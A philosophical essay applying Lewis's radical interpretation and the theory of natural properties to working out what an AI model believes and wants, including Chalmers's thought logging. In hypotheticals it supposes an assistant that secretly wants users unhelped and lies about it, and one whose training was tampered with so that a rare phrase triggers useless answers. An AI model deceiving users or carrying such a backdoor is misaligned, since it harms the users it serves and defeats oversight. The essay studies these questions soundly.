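# Naturalness as a tie-breaker between interpretations of AI systems

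## How two interpretations can fit the same evidence

In the philosophy of mind, interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation assigns to it. An interpretation specifies all the system's beliefs and desires, including their contents and strengths. On this view, no further fact could show the best interpretation to be mistaken. The view therefore depends on what makes one interpretation better than another, and it is in difficulty if two contradictory interpretations are equally good. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that a system's behaviour and evidence always fit such rival interpretations equally well. He looked for part of the remedy in naturalness, roughly the degree to which a property marks a real similarity among the things that have it. Lewis was writing about human beings, but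 much the same problem arises for AI systems, whose developers can inspect every number in the machine and still be unsure what it believes and what it is trying to bring about.

Interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald describe it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system need not have a particular neuron for each belief, or be conscious or intelligent. To exclude thermometers, some interpretationists also require that talk of beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) have beliefs and desires on every viable version of the view. Other philosophers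 reject interpretationism or deny that these systems have minds at all, and the problem of rival interpretations arises only if there is something to interpret.

### Lewis's problem about Karl

Lewis gave the standard statement of the task in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), before he raised his worry about rival interpretations. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and nothing about his mind. That includes the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. From these facts, we have to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

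Lewis used the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise his question, "how do the facts determine these facts?" He did not intend it as a method, and nobody could carry it out. He assumes that the physical facts settle the mental ones as far as anything does, so two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe. It also follows that if the physical facts leave open what Karl believes, there is no answer.

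What takes us from particles to beliefs, for Lewis, is the common-sense theory of persons, the mass of platitudes by which people ordinarily make sense of one another. He draws six constraints from it. Four concern language. The other two bear directly on belief and desire:

- The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, the interpretation should contain beliefs and desires on which raising it was a good idea. Lewis wanted to spell this out with decision theory: of the things Karl could have done, the one he did should have the highest expected value, or tie for it.
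- The Principle of Charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to, by our lights, given the life he has led. If his evidence was misleading, a charitable interpreter gives him the false beliefs that we would have formed in his place.

Lewis later regrouped this material under two headings, fit and charity. Fit is how well an interpretation makes sense of what the system does, given the evidence it has received. Charity is the rule that an interpretation should make the system's beliefs and desires reasonable. Two incompatible interpretations tie when they fit equally well.

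In 1974 Lewis accepted some kinds of indeterminacy. There might be several ways to parse Karl's sentences without changing their truth conditions. There might also be no perfect solution, only various compromises among the constraints, as perhaps with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he would not accept two perfect solutions that disagree about Karl's beliefs or desires. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he wrote, the proof would show that some constraint was still missing.

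### From Karl to a language model

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, extends Lewis's task to AI. His version, which he calls computational interpretation, is to work out a system's attitudes from the computational facts about it and the relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts are its structure, its weights (the numbers fixed in training), its activations (the numbers that vary from input to input), its inputs and outputs, and its history. Lewis's scenario was fictional because nobody has all the facts about Karl's brain. Engineers do have nearly all the algorithmic facts about a model, so Chalmers observes that interpretation becomes more of a real-life task.

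Chalmers's practical goal is thought logging. A thought logger would take the facts about a model as input and output a running list of its attitudes. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning the game, then a judgement that a certain queen move will win, held with credence 0.8 (degree of belief, from 0 to 1), then the goal of making that move, then the move. The entries have to distinguish attitudes as well as topics, since a system that expects a war is very different from one that aims at a war. Chalmers also allows the log to record "generalized" attitudes, which are models and goals in a sense that even a thermostat can satisfy, so the project can proceed without first settling whether machines have minds.

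A researcher with full access to the weights can work out which internal state follows which, and what output the model would give to any input. But these facts connect states to other states and to outputs, and they don't by themselves settle what goes in the log. To conclude that a state is *about* the user's welfare, the researcher also needs a theory of what gives a state its content, which philosophers call a metasemantics or, for mental states in particular, a psychosemantics. Chalmers says that no complete theory of this sort exists. Existing theories mostly appeal to information (a state represents what it correlates with) or to use (a state represents what it steers behaviour towards), and he reports a widespread belief that neither is enough alone. He also notes that use-based theories often leave contents indeterminate.

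In Lewis's example, an interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl, down to the last particle, but the question of what determines the contents of Karl's beliefs and desires is still open.

### Exchanging worlds

It is easy to construct a tie between two interpretations of an AI assistant. Suppose a user asks the assistant a question, and it gives answer A when it could have given answer B. A "world" here means a way things could be, specified in every detail. In each world, the answer either helps the user or doesn't, and the number of stars at some fixed moment is either odd or even. The assistant has no evidence about whether that number is odd or even.

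On the plain interpretation, the assistant wants to help and thinks that A will probably do so. Conditional on giving A, it has credence 0.45 that A helps and the number of stars is odd, and 0.05 that A doesn't help and the number is odd. Its credences are the same for an even number. It values worlds where its answer helps at 10 and the others at 0. Giving A is worth the average of these values weighted by the credences, which is 0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9. The assistant thinks B is as likely to fail as to help, so giving B is worth 5. It would therefore give A, so the interpretation fits the evidence.

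We get the reversed interpretation by swapping each helpful world with its unhelpful partner, giving each the other's credence and value. On this interpretation, the assistant wants the user to go unhelped and is 90 per cent confident that A will lead to that. A is still worth 9. We get the mixed interpretation, shown in the last column, by making the swap only where the number of stars is even.

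| Worlds where the assistant gives A | Plain: credence, value | Reversed: credence, value | Mixed: credence, value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helps, stars odd | 0.45, 10 | 0.05, 0 | 0.45, 10 |
| A does not help, stars odd | 0.05, 0 | 0.45, 10 | 0.05, 0 |
| A helps, stars even | 0.45, 10 | 0.05, 0 | 0.05, 0 |
| A does not help, stars even | 0.05, 0 | 0.45, 10 | 0.45, 10 |
| **Worth of giving A** | 9 | 9 | 9 |

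On the mixed interpretation, the assistant wants its answer to be helpful if and only if the number of stars is odd. Its credence that A helps has dropped to 0.5, but it is 90 per cent confident that A meets this condition. It also treats the stars as evidence about the user, since it thinks A is very likely to help if the number is odd and very unlikely to help if it is even. Making the same swaps among the worlds where it gives B leaves B at 5, because each credence moves together with its value and the sum keeps the same terms. A beats B by the same margin on all three interpretations.

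A strange interpretation can fit the same behavior as a sensible one because it pairs a strange desire with an equally strange belief, and the two cancel out. Lewis gives this argument in general form. He represents an interpretation by two functions, C and V. C gives each world a probability and represents the system's initial beliefs. V gives each world a number for how desirable it is. When the system receives evidence E, it moves to the probabilities conditional on E. The interpretation fits if, whatever the evidence, the system then does something with at least as high an expected value as any alternative.

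The worth of doing A after evidence E is

Σ C(w)V(w) ÷ Σ C(w),

where both sums run over the worlds w in which the system receives E and does A. Suppose we exchange two worlds that agree about all the evidence the system ever receives and everything it ever does. Then either both of them figure in these sums or neither does. The exchange changes the order of the terms and leaves the totals alone. The probability of each course of evidence also stays the same, so the two interpretations remain level as the system learns. That is the general condition: each exchanged pair of worlds must agree in the system's evidence and actions. Any number of such exchanges, in any combination, preserves fit.

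We can exchange two worlds only if the assistant has the same evidence in both, and this rules out some exchanges. Suppose users complain when, and only when, an answer fails to help, and the assistant responds to complaints by trying again. We can't exchange a helpful world without a complaint for an unhelpful world with one, because the assistant's evidence differs between them. If we did, the reversed interpretation would have the assistant learn from a complaint that it had got what it wanted, and its second attempt would make no sense. But there are also possible worlds where a user complains about an answer that helped, and we can exchange those with worlds where the complaint was justified. Under the resulting interpretation, the assistant believes that it helped by accident, wants to undo this, and tries again in order to fail. Feedback therefore restricts which worlds we can exchange,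 but suitable ones remain, since, as Lewis points out, any decent world has counterparts that look the same to the subject while everything out of the subject's sight is horrendously nasty.

Two interpretations can also tie when one is not a reshuffling of the other. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott (2021) reconstructs the argument in detail, with an example of three worlds that share the same evidence and behaviour. Credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with values of 3, 6 and 9 give the group an expected value of 7, as do credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 with values of 7, 7 and 5. The interpretations tie as long as the group's total credence and expected value stay the same.

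The assistant's statements about itself do not break the tie. Writing that it wants to help is one more action, and the system's actions are the same in exchanged worlds. The words may well have their usual meaning. Lederman and Mahowald defend the idea that a model's text can inherit its meaning from the human text it was trained on. If the words do have that meaning, the statement is insincere on the reversed interpretation, which fits a system that wants its user to go unhelped and prefers to hide this.

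Correlation is a more serious candidate because it brings in something other than use. Perhaps some internal state of the assistant represents helpfulness because it became active in training just when an answer was helpful. This would count against the reversed interpretation, but less against the mixed one. The number of stars at the fixed moment is either odd or even. If it is odd, an actual answer is helpful exactly when it is helpful-if-and-only-if-the-stars-are-odd, so no actual answer separates the two. (If it is even, the same holds with "even" in place of "odd".) Telling them apart would require appealing to what the state *would* have correlated with under a different number of stars, and training contains no such cases.

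Representation theorems from decision theory seem to contradict Lewis, but Elliott argues that the conflict is only apparent. Philosophers have widely taken these theorems, proved by Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, to show that if an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms, only one system of credences and values can account for those choices. In Lewis's theory, an agent's options are ways of behaving, and exchanges leave its preferences among them unchanged. The theorems derive uniqueness from a much richer preference ranking, and anyone who wants to use them for interpretation first has to explain how behaviour could supply that ranking. As I understand Elliott's account, the mathematics on both sides is sound, but the theorems do not help with Karl.

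Lewis called his simplifications "dire". They left out changes in basic values, the role of intentions and the limits of logical competence, among other things. He conjectured, but did not prove, that including them would still leave more than one interpretation that fits the evidence.

### What hangs on a tie

The plain, reversed and mixed interpretations all predict the same behaviour from the assistant after any evidence it could receive, so no experiment on its behaviour can decide between them. For an interpretationist, there is also no hidden fact that the experiments have missed. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis accepts that if several interpretations beat the rest and tie with one another, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that those interpretations conflict. He allows us to credit Karl only with the attitudes that all the tied interpretations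 assign or, more daringly, with every attitude that any of them assigns. Neither option is much use for the assistant. Under the first, we can say that it prefers giving A to giving B, but not whether it wants to help anyone, because the three interpretations disagree about that. Under the second, we have to say that it both wants to help and wants not to.

A tie between the plain and reversed interpretations would matter because people want more than prediction from talk of beliefs and goals. Chalmers defends such talk partly because it explains *why* a system acted, which a description of the algorithm does not, and he expects knowing a system's goals to matter for safety. Readers would be reassured by a log that records "goal: help the user" and alarmed by one that records "goal: leave the user unhelped", but if the two interpretations tie, the same weights and behaviour support both logs.

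*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, raises this objection to thought logging. It argues that if many incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation, there may be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires for a logger to recover. The log's contents would then depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand, not on facts fixed by the system. The abstract relies on the older indeterminacy arguments of W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson and does not construct a tie itself, but Lewis's exchange of worlds is an example of one. The objection applies only to thought logging as an interpretationist would carry it out, and Chalmers leaves room for theories that give information a role alongside use. The abstract therefore ends with a choice between giving up interpretationism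 for AI systems and finding and defending stricter constraints.

Lewis took the second course. The stricter constraint cannot come from fit, because every exchange preserves fit, and the rival interpretations would also fit any further data about the assistant's evidence and actions. The three interpretations do differ in the contents they assign to the assistant's thoughts. "Helpful" is an ordinary thing to want, and "helpful if and only if the number of stars is odd" is a bizarre one. Can this difference in content, apart from anything the assistant does, make one interpretation correct and another wrong?

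## What makes a property natural

The property "helpful" seems ordinary, while "helpful if and only if the number of stars is odd" seems bizarre. Lewis held that this difference lies in the properties themselves, not just in how they strike us, and would remain if nobody ever thought about either. This claim needs some argument because, on his own theory of properties, both are equally real.

### Too many properties

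For Lewis, a property is a class of possible things. The property of being a donkey is the class of all donkeys, actual and merely possible, and anything in the class has the property. Any class counts as a property, however unrelated its members, so one particular teaspoon and every possible dragon share a property that nothing else has. Few philosophers share Lewis's belief that merely possible donkeys exist, but properties are similarly abundant if every way of classifying things, however arbitrary, corresponds to a property.

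Lewis used this abundance to supply contents for words and thoughts, since people can talk about very odd properties. The standard example is grue, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced in 1954. A thing is grue if it is either green and observed before some chosen time t, or blue and not observed before t. Grue things do not all resemble one another, but even to say this we need a property for the word "grue" to stand for.

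Abundant properties don't help us say how things resemble or differ, because, as Lewis put it, "too much structure is no better than none." Any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or utterly unlike. If things were alike to the extent that they share properties, every pair would be equally alike. Everything would also be changing all the time, if gaining or losing any property counted as a change.

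Lewis therefore called a small minority of properties natural. Things that share a natural property resemble one another, and natural properties are the ones that affect what things can cause. The most natural are the perfectly natural properties, which are few and fundamental. If we knew exactly which things had each of them, and which stood in each perfectly natural relation, everything else about the world would follow, but not if we left some of them out. Lewis looked to physics for candidates, such as charge and mass, and thought that nobody could give the full list until physics had a final theory. A dualist about the mind might add some conscious states.

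Lewis allowed for several accounts of what makes a property perfectly natural. David Armstrong, whose work prompted Lewis's, believed in universals, which are entities wholly present in each thing that has them. A property could be perfectly natural because its instances share a universal. Perfect naturalness could also be a fact with no further explanation, or we could define it in terms of resemblance.

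Properties that are not perfectly natural can still be more or less natural. Metallic things may share no single universal, but a family of closely related universals could make being metallic fairly natural. The philosopher Cian Dorr gives two comparisons in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Natural Properties*. Being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, and being a triangle is more natural than being a figure with three to five sides, none more than one and a half times as long as any other. "Natural" here is the opposite of "arbitrary" or "gerrymandered", not of "man-made".

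### One ranking, many jobs

Lewis used naturalness to define duplicates as well as to account for resemblance. Two perfect copies of a coin do not share all their properties, since one may be within five feet of a certain proton and the other not. They are duplicates, on his definition, because we can match the parts of one with the parts of the other so that matching parts have the same perfectly natural properties and stand in the same perfectly natural relations.

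Lewis also uses naturalness in his theory of the laws of nature. He takes the laws to be the regularities that follow from whichever true theory best combines simplicity with information. But he noticed that any theory, however complicated, can be made to look simple. We can invent a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true, and "Everything is F" then has the same content as the whole theory. The best theory would therefore contain every truth, and every regularity would be a law. To prevent this, Lewis required competing theories to use predicates only for perfectly natural properties.

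Lewis's remaining job for naturalness was to explain why some properties are more eligible than others, meaning better suited by their own nature to be the content of a thought or word. This is the job that bears on Karl and the assistant. It requires the whole scale of naturalness, because people think about cats and puddles far more than about charge.

In *Naturalness* (2013), Dorr and Hawthorne collect eleven claims that Lewis makes or assumes about naturalness and ask how many of them a single ranking of properties could satisfy. They take no side for or against natural properties. They recommend the question because it gives enthusiasts and sceptics something more definite to argue about than whether reality has "joints".

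Some of Lewis's claims about naturalness conflict. Suppose we rank properties by resemblance, measured by how similar the two least similar things that could share the property are. Then being both negatively charged and grue is at least as natural as being negatively charged, since everything with the first property also has the second. The most natural properties would probably be those that specify every detail of a thing. If we instead rank properties by how sharply the things that have them differ from the things that don't, every property is exactly as natural as its negation. Neither result fits Lewis's other claims, under which adding conditions to a property usually makes it less natural.

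Dorr and Hawthorne do not conclude that Lewis's notion is incoherent, and they suggest looser ways of connecting naturalness with similarity. Still, an interpreter should be careful about treating evidence that a property plays one role of naturalness as evidence that it plays another. For example, green things resemble one another more than grue things do, but it takes a further argument to show that this makes green the better candidate for what somebody is thinking about.

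### Counting the terms in a definition

Lewis said little about what determines how natural a property is. In a passage that Hall, Rabern and Schwarz quote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, he wrote that "chains of definability" connect less elite things to the most elite. The chains are long for cats, pencils and puddles, and far longer for the utterly ineligible. This suggests measuring a property's naturalness by the length of its shortest definition in a chosen stock of basic terms, where a shorter definition means a more natural property.

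Green and grue seem to be an easy case. If our basic terms are "green", "blue" and "observed before t", we can define green with one term. Grue takes four, counting the repeated one, because a thing is grue if it is green and observed before t, or blue and not observed before t.

Goodman pointed out that somebody could start from different terms. A thing is bleen if it is either blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. Somebody who takes "grue", "bleen" and "observed before t" as basic would define a green thing as one that is either grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t. Green then takes four terms to express, while grue takes one.

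| Property | Terms needed, starting from "green" and "blue" | Terms needed, starting from "grue" and "bleen" |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | 4 |
| Blue | 1 | 4 |
| Grue | 4 | 1 |
| Bleen | 4 | 1 |

(Both columns also allow "observed before t", and the counts include repeated uses of a term.)

The definition of grue mentions a time only if we start from green and blue. If we start from grue and bleen, the definition of green mentions a time instead, so this feature doesn't show that grue is the odd one.

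The assistant's case works in the same way. Let "stelpful" mean helpful if the number of stars is odd, and not helpful if it is even. Then "helpful" can be defined as stelpful if the number of stars is odd, and not stelpful if it is even. An interpreter whose basic vocabulary included "stelpful" would count the plain interpretation as the gerrymandered one.

Definition length can therefore rank properties only after someone chooses the basic terms, and a different choice can reverse the ranking. Lewis's basic terms are those for the perfectly natural properties, plus some logical vocabulary. He thinks this is the right choice whatever language people use, so having a short word for grue would not make grue any more natural. The way of counting can still vary, since we might penalise "or" more heavily than "and", or use the length of a computer program instead of a definition. Dorr and Hawthorne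 think Lewis could accept such variations.

### The problem of scale

Physics has no basic terms for being green, being a chair or believing something. A definition of "chair" in terms of charge, mass and distance would have to cover chairs of every material and shape, and perhaps the purposes of the people who made them. A definition of "belief" would have to cover every physical arrangement that could amount to believing something. These definitions would be enormous and might be infinite.

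Definition length can't show which of two properties is more natural if both definitions are infinite. The philosopher Theodore Sider raised the worry in 1995 that green and grue would both have infinite definitions and so come out equally natural. He later became more optimistic that the properties we care about have finite definitions.

Finite definitions raise a different problem, because some gerrymandered properties have very short ones. Sider's example in *Lewis on Naturalness* is schmass, which is a thing's mass if it has unit negative charge, and twice its mass otherwise. We can define having a schmass of five grams in four terms: unit negative charge and a mass of five grams, or no unit negative charge and a mass of two and a half grams. Judged by definition length, this property is vastly more natural than being a chair. Verónica Gómez Sánchez argued in 2022 that such rankings are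 wrong. She holds that being in pain, even if it has a finite definition in fundamental terms, is more natural than some properties with strictly simpler definitions.

This could seriously undermine Lewis's use of naturalness. On a further interpretation, the assistant wants only that the universe contain more negatively charged particles than positively charged ones. It has no evidence about this, but it is 90 per cent confident that there are more negative particles if it gives answer A, and 50 per cent confident if it gives B. With values of 10 and 0 as before, A is worth 9 and B is worth 5. We can choose its confidence levels to match the plain interpretation after any other evidence too, so the two interpretations tie. The particle condition has a short definition in physical terms, while "helpful" has a very long one. If naturalness is definition length, it wrongly favours the particle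 interpretation. Charity may still count against that interpretation, since the assistant has no reason to connect its answers with particles.

Definition length works better when we build the rival from the ordinary property. Presumably the shortest physical definition of "grue" contains those of "green" and "blue" plus something about observation, and that of "stelpful" contains the definition of "helpful" plus something about stars. If the definitions are finite, the ordinary property has the shorter one in both cases. The difficulty comes when the rivals belong to different levels, as helpfulness and charge do.

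Degrees of naturalness can also be based on similarity, which avoids the detour through physics. All possible things are laid out in a space, with similar things close together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties*, Dorr describes a model of this kind that Lewis developed in 2001. A property is less natural the greater its spread, which is the distance between its least similar instances. It is also less natural the greater its scatter, which is the extent to which things that lack the property lie among things that have it. Grue has a large spread because its instances include both green things and blue things. It also has a lot of scatter, because an unobserved green emerald is not grue even if it looks exactly like an observed one that is. Being a chair could be fairly natural by these measures, however long its physical definition is.

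Lewis denied that spread and scatter alone determine how natural a property is. A complete description of a single thing has almost none of either, but we wouldn't want to call it maximally natural. Judgements of similarity also shift with context. Dorr and Hawthorne ask whether Bill Clinton is more similar to Albert Einstein than to Fred Astaire, and it is hard to believe that the answer doesn't depend on our purposes. Explaining naturalness in terms of similarity also risks circularity if we then use naturalness to explain similarity. And it isn't obvious how natural "helpful" would be by this standard, since a recipe, a proof and a kind word can all be helpful answers but have little else in common.

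Jonathan Schaffer's alternative, proposed in 2004, is to give up the special status of physics and accept that scientific theories at every level, including biology and psychology, pick out elite properties. One of his reasons was that the world may be infinitely complex, with no bottom level from which to define everything else. If psychology supplies some of the basic terms, "belief" may need only a short definition, or none. The drawback is that the elite properties are no longer a minimal basis for everything else, since the biological facts presumably follow from the physical ones. We would also need to know which disciplines count. Chairs figure in no science that I can think of, and helpfulness is a doubtful case. Sider suggests a compromise in which the length of a definition still matters, but so do other things, such as whether the property figures in simple and powerful generalisations.

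Hall, Rabern and Schwarz call it a "difficult, important, and entirely open question" whether definition length succeeds as a measure of naturalness. That seems fair to me. The measure explains why Lewis thought a few fundamental properties could determine how natural all the others are, but nobody has shown that it ranks the properties we ordinarily think about where he needed them.

### Simplicity, salience and projectibility

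Lewis's distinction between more and less natural properties differs from the older distinction between simple and complex ones, though the two are easy to confuse. Gottfried Leibniz and Bertrand Russell thought complex properties were made up of simpler ones, as words are made up of letters. Naturalness doesn't require properties to be composed this way. For Lewis, properties that necessarily have the same instances are the same property, so being charged is identical to being both charged-or-red and charged-or-not-red. We can build even a perfectly natural property out of others without making it less natural.

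A property's naturalness does not depend on whether people notice or care about it. Most café customers care whether their drink is a cappuccino and never think about its carbon dioxide, but being composed entirely of carbon dioxide molecules is a more natural property than being a cappuccino. Those who use the notion as Lewis did hold that the ranking would be the same if our interests were very different or there were no intelligent life. Goodman and, more recently, Shamik Dasgupta have denied that the distinction belongs to the world at all. Someone who agrees with them could still rank properties by human similarity judgements and interests, but that would be a different, human-relative notion.

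Projectibility, or fitness for induction, is closer to what Lewis had in mind. Suppose every emerald observed before t has been green. Then every one has also been grue. If we infer that all emeralds are green, we expect the unobserved ones to be green, but if we infer that all emeralds are grue, we expect them to be blue. Lewis clearly wanted the naturalness of green to have something to do with why only the first inference is reasonable, but he left few clues about the connection.

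Dorr and Hawthorne show that the link between naturalness and induction can't be simple. In their example, the rule that every coin toss is fair and independent of the others is a very natural way to assign probabilities, but someone who started with it would still give heads a credence of one half after watching a coin land heads a thousand times in a row. They suggest that a reasonable starting point might average over many ways of assigning probabilities and give the more natural ones more weight. That would not make every projectible property natural. After finding caffeine in many cappuccinos, we can reasonably expect it in the next one, although being a cappuccino ranks low in naturalness.

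### Doing without perfect naturalness

Some philosophers like Lewis's theory of laws because it does without mysterious causal powers, and they find a basic division between natural and unnatural properties just as mysterious. In *No Work for a Theory of Universals* (2015), Eddon and Meacham argue that these philosophers can keep most of what Lewis built without assuming the division.

Eddon and Meacham begin with the trick of stating a whole theory as "everything is F". Lewis blocked it by restricting the language in which theories can be stated. Eddon and Meacham prefer to allow any language and add a further standard, salience, which covers how useful, unified and explanatory a theory is. "Everything is F" does very badly by that standard, because nobody could use it to explain anything. We apply our present standards even when we ask what the laws would have been in other circumstances.

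Eddon and Meacham replace Lewis's perfectly natural properties with surrogates, the properties that the predicates of the best theory stand for. Two things are then duplicates, for example, if we can match their parts so that the matched parts have the same surrogate properties and stand in the same surrogate relations. Surrogates can also replace natural properties in a theory of what words refer to. We would then need to know what the best theory's predicates stand for before we could use surrogates to explain reference. Eddon and Meacham argue that this isn't circular, because the competing theories are in formal languages whose meanings we stipulate from the start, so only natural languages need the explanation.

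The proposal has drawbacks. Surrogates are all properties that the best theory of the actual world mentions, so there could not have been fundamental properties entirely foreign to our world. Eddon and Meacham accept this and argue that people who distrust naturalness will not much mind losing these possibilities. They also concede that salience needs a clearer definition. The choice of surrogates also seems to depend on us in some way, since the standards are ours, though it does not follow that the laws would change if our standards did.

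In Goodman's example, an interpreter could use surrogates in place of perfectly natural properties. The surrogates would supply the basic terms, and we could measure the length of definitions written in those terms. But if the best theory is a theory of physics, its predicates will be about as far from "helpful" as charge and mass are, and the problem of scale will remain.

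## Naturalness as part of reasonable belief and desire

Philosophers have no agreed way of measuring naturalness, but most people would rank green above grue, and Lewis's answer to the exchange argument needs only comparisons like that one. He gave it in the last pages of *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Fit can't decide between a sensible interpretation and the perverse ones that we get from it by exchanging worlds.
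2. The correct interpretation must also be charitable. It must assign beliefs and desires that are reasonable for a subject with that history.
3. Other things being equal, reasonable beliefs and desires have natural contents.
4. So if two interpretations fit equally well and only one has gerrymandered contents, that one is incorrect, other things being equal.

In this argument, charity mainly concerns the biases Karl brings to his evidence and the things he wants for their own sake, which Lewis represents by the functions C and V.

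The third step was new in 1983, and Lewis supports it with examples rather than an argument. We credit people with a bias towards believing that things are green, not grue. We also credit them with a basic desire for long life, rather than a desire to live long if they were not born on a Monday and to live for an even number of weeks if they were. For someone who knows he was born on a Tuesday, the two desires would lead to the same choices, yet we assume he simply wants a long life. Lewis treats the content of a belief or desire as a property that the subject takes himself to have, or wants to have, so a ranking of properties is also a ranking of contents.

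Lewis treats a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein in the same way. A pupil sees a plus sign and intends to add. The puzzle is why we should say this rather than that he intends to "quadd", where quadding gives the same results as adding for small numbers, but gives 5 if any of the numbers is above a certain bound. It may not help to ask what the pupil would do with larger numbers, since he might just put his homework aside. Lewis thinks the naive answer is correct, that adding is going on in the same way, and he calls quadding "worse by a disjunction". Somebody could intend to quadd, but he would have to do something to make that interpretation fit better, such as explicitly deciding to tease philosophers by quadding from now on. Otherwise, the default interpretation is that he intends to add.

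On Lewis's view, being natural is part of what makes something the content of a thought, so we have to favour natural contents to find out what people think. He denies that we first find out what they think and then notice that their thoughts are mostly about natural properties. The constraint is therefore part of an account of what having a goal is, not a prediction about psychology, and it gives no reason to expect that training will produce AI systems with tidy goals.

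### Applying the constraint to the assistant

On the mixed interpretation, the assistant wants its answer to help if and only if the number of stars is odd. The plain interpretation is now better, because the two fit equally well but only the mixed one has gerrymandered contents.

Charity might seem to be enough to reject the mixed interpretation, without any appeal to naturalness. On that interpretation, the assistant treats the stars as evidence about the user. This looks like a superstition, and charity counts against attributing superstitions.

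An answer is "stelpful" if it is helpful and the number of stars is odd, or unhelpful and the number is even. On the mixed interpretation, the assistant is 90 per cent confident that A is stelpful, whatever the number of stars. On the plain interpretation, it is 90 per cent confident that A is stelpful if the number is odd, and 10 per cent confident if it is even. The plain interpretation therefore looks superstitious when we describe the assistant's beliefs in terms of stelpfulness, just as the mixed one does when we describe them in terms of helpfulness. To fault only the mixed one, we need a reason to care about helpfulness instead of stelpfulness, and Lewis's reason is that helpfulness is more natural.

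Naturalness doesn't favor either the plain interpretation or the reversed one, on which the assistant wants the user to go unhelped and thinks that A will achieve this. Both interpretations divide the possible worlds into those where the user gets help and those where the user doesn't. They differ over which side the assistant values and which side it expects. "Unhelpful" may take one more word to define than "helpful", but it would be strange for that one word to determine the assistant's whole character.

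One of Lewis's own examples has the same structure. As Schwarz (2006) tells it in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, Mary orders mushroom soup. She may want soup, or she may want a saucer of mud and believe that ordering soup will get her one. Mud is hardly less natural than soup, so the choice between these interpretations has to rest on a different part of charity. Lewis's rule was that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible.

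A similar rule would be less useful for interpreting the assistant, because a wish to leave people unhelped is nasty but intelligible. Charity about beliefs is more promising. Suppose the assistant has evidence that answers like A usually help. Then it ought to expect A to help, but the reversed interpretation makes it 90 per cent confident that A won't. Once we set its credence that A helps at 0.9, fit with its choice rules out the reversed desire. A system with that credence that wanted the user unhelped would value A at 1 and B at 5, and would have given B.

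This assumes that the assistant has such evidence. Its training text presumably contains many requests for help and reports of their results. But training might be more like the evolution of a species than like showing evidence to a person. In that case, an interpreter would have to argue that expecting A to help is a reasonable starting assumption, and it is less clear what would make it reasonable.

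### Tie-breaker, weight or part of rationality

We can understand the constraint in at least three ways. Naturalness could be a pure tie-breaker, which an interpreter uses only to choose between interpretations that fit equally well. It could be a factor weighed against fit, so that a large gain in naturalness makes up for a small loss of fit. Or it could be a component of rationality, which matters only insofar as gerrymandered attitudes are unreasonable.

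Suppose somebody has tampered with the assistant's training so that it gives useless answers whenever a message contains a certain rare phrase. We might say that it wants to help and the phrase makes it malfunction, or that it wants to help unless the message contains the phrase, in which case it wants not to help. The desire with the exception fits everything the assistant does, while the simple desire fits all but a few cases. If naturalness is only a tie-breaker, we should attribute the desire with the exception because it fits better. If we instead weigh naturalness against fit, we may attribute the simple desire, and a thought log would then record the useless answers as slips.

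Treating naturalness as part of rationality explains why it counts but not how much, so we could combine this reading with either of the others. It also means we should ask whether the tampered assistant's odd desire would be reasonable for a system with its history. A tie-breaker based on definition length would choose the rival interpretation on which the assistant cares only about the balance of positive and negative particles, but that interpretation does badly if we ask which attitudes are reasonable.

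Lewis's words support all three readings. In 1983, he wrote that the principles of charity select among interpretations that fit equally well, which suggests that naturalness is a tie-breaker. He also included the preference for natural contents among those principles, which suggests that it is a component of rationality. But when he discussed words in the same paper, he treated naturalness more like a weight. He asked for "some give and take" between it and other factors, and described the would-be quadder as tilting a balance. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), in a passage that Schwarz quotes, he wrote of naturalness and the truth of the speaker's theory that "the two desiderata trade off". Schwarz also notes that Lewis never ranked his constraints on mental states in detail, so anyone who treats naturalness as a weight will have to say how much it counts against the other constraints.

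In *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023), Elliott favours something close to the tie-breaker. On his account of Lewis, contents are labels we use to track what mental states do, much as we use numbers to track temperatures. Fit requires the relations among the labels to mirror the causal relations among the states. More than one system of labels will meet this requirement, just as more than one scale can represent temperature. Charity (Elliott calls it "humanity") then supplies fixed points, like the choice of a unit and a zero.

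Celsius and Fahrenheit are equally correct, and the choice between them is conventional. If contents are like temperature readings, one could object that the choice between the plain and mixed interpretations is conventional too. Elliott would presumably answer that the extra constraints belong to folk psychology, the common-sense theory that gives "belief" and "desire" their meaning. Someone who used the mixed interpretation could predict everything the assistant does, but would not be describing its beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense.

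### What Lewis meant

Many philosophers have attributed a simpler doctrine to Lewis, that a predicate means the most natural property that roughly fits its use. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* (2013), calls this the orthodox interpretation and lists some of his own earlier work among the examples. If that interpretation were right, naturalness would apply to one word at a time. To apply it to the assistant's thoughts, we would first have to find something like words inside the model.

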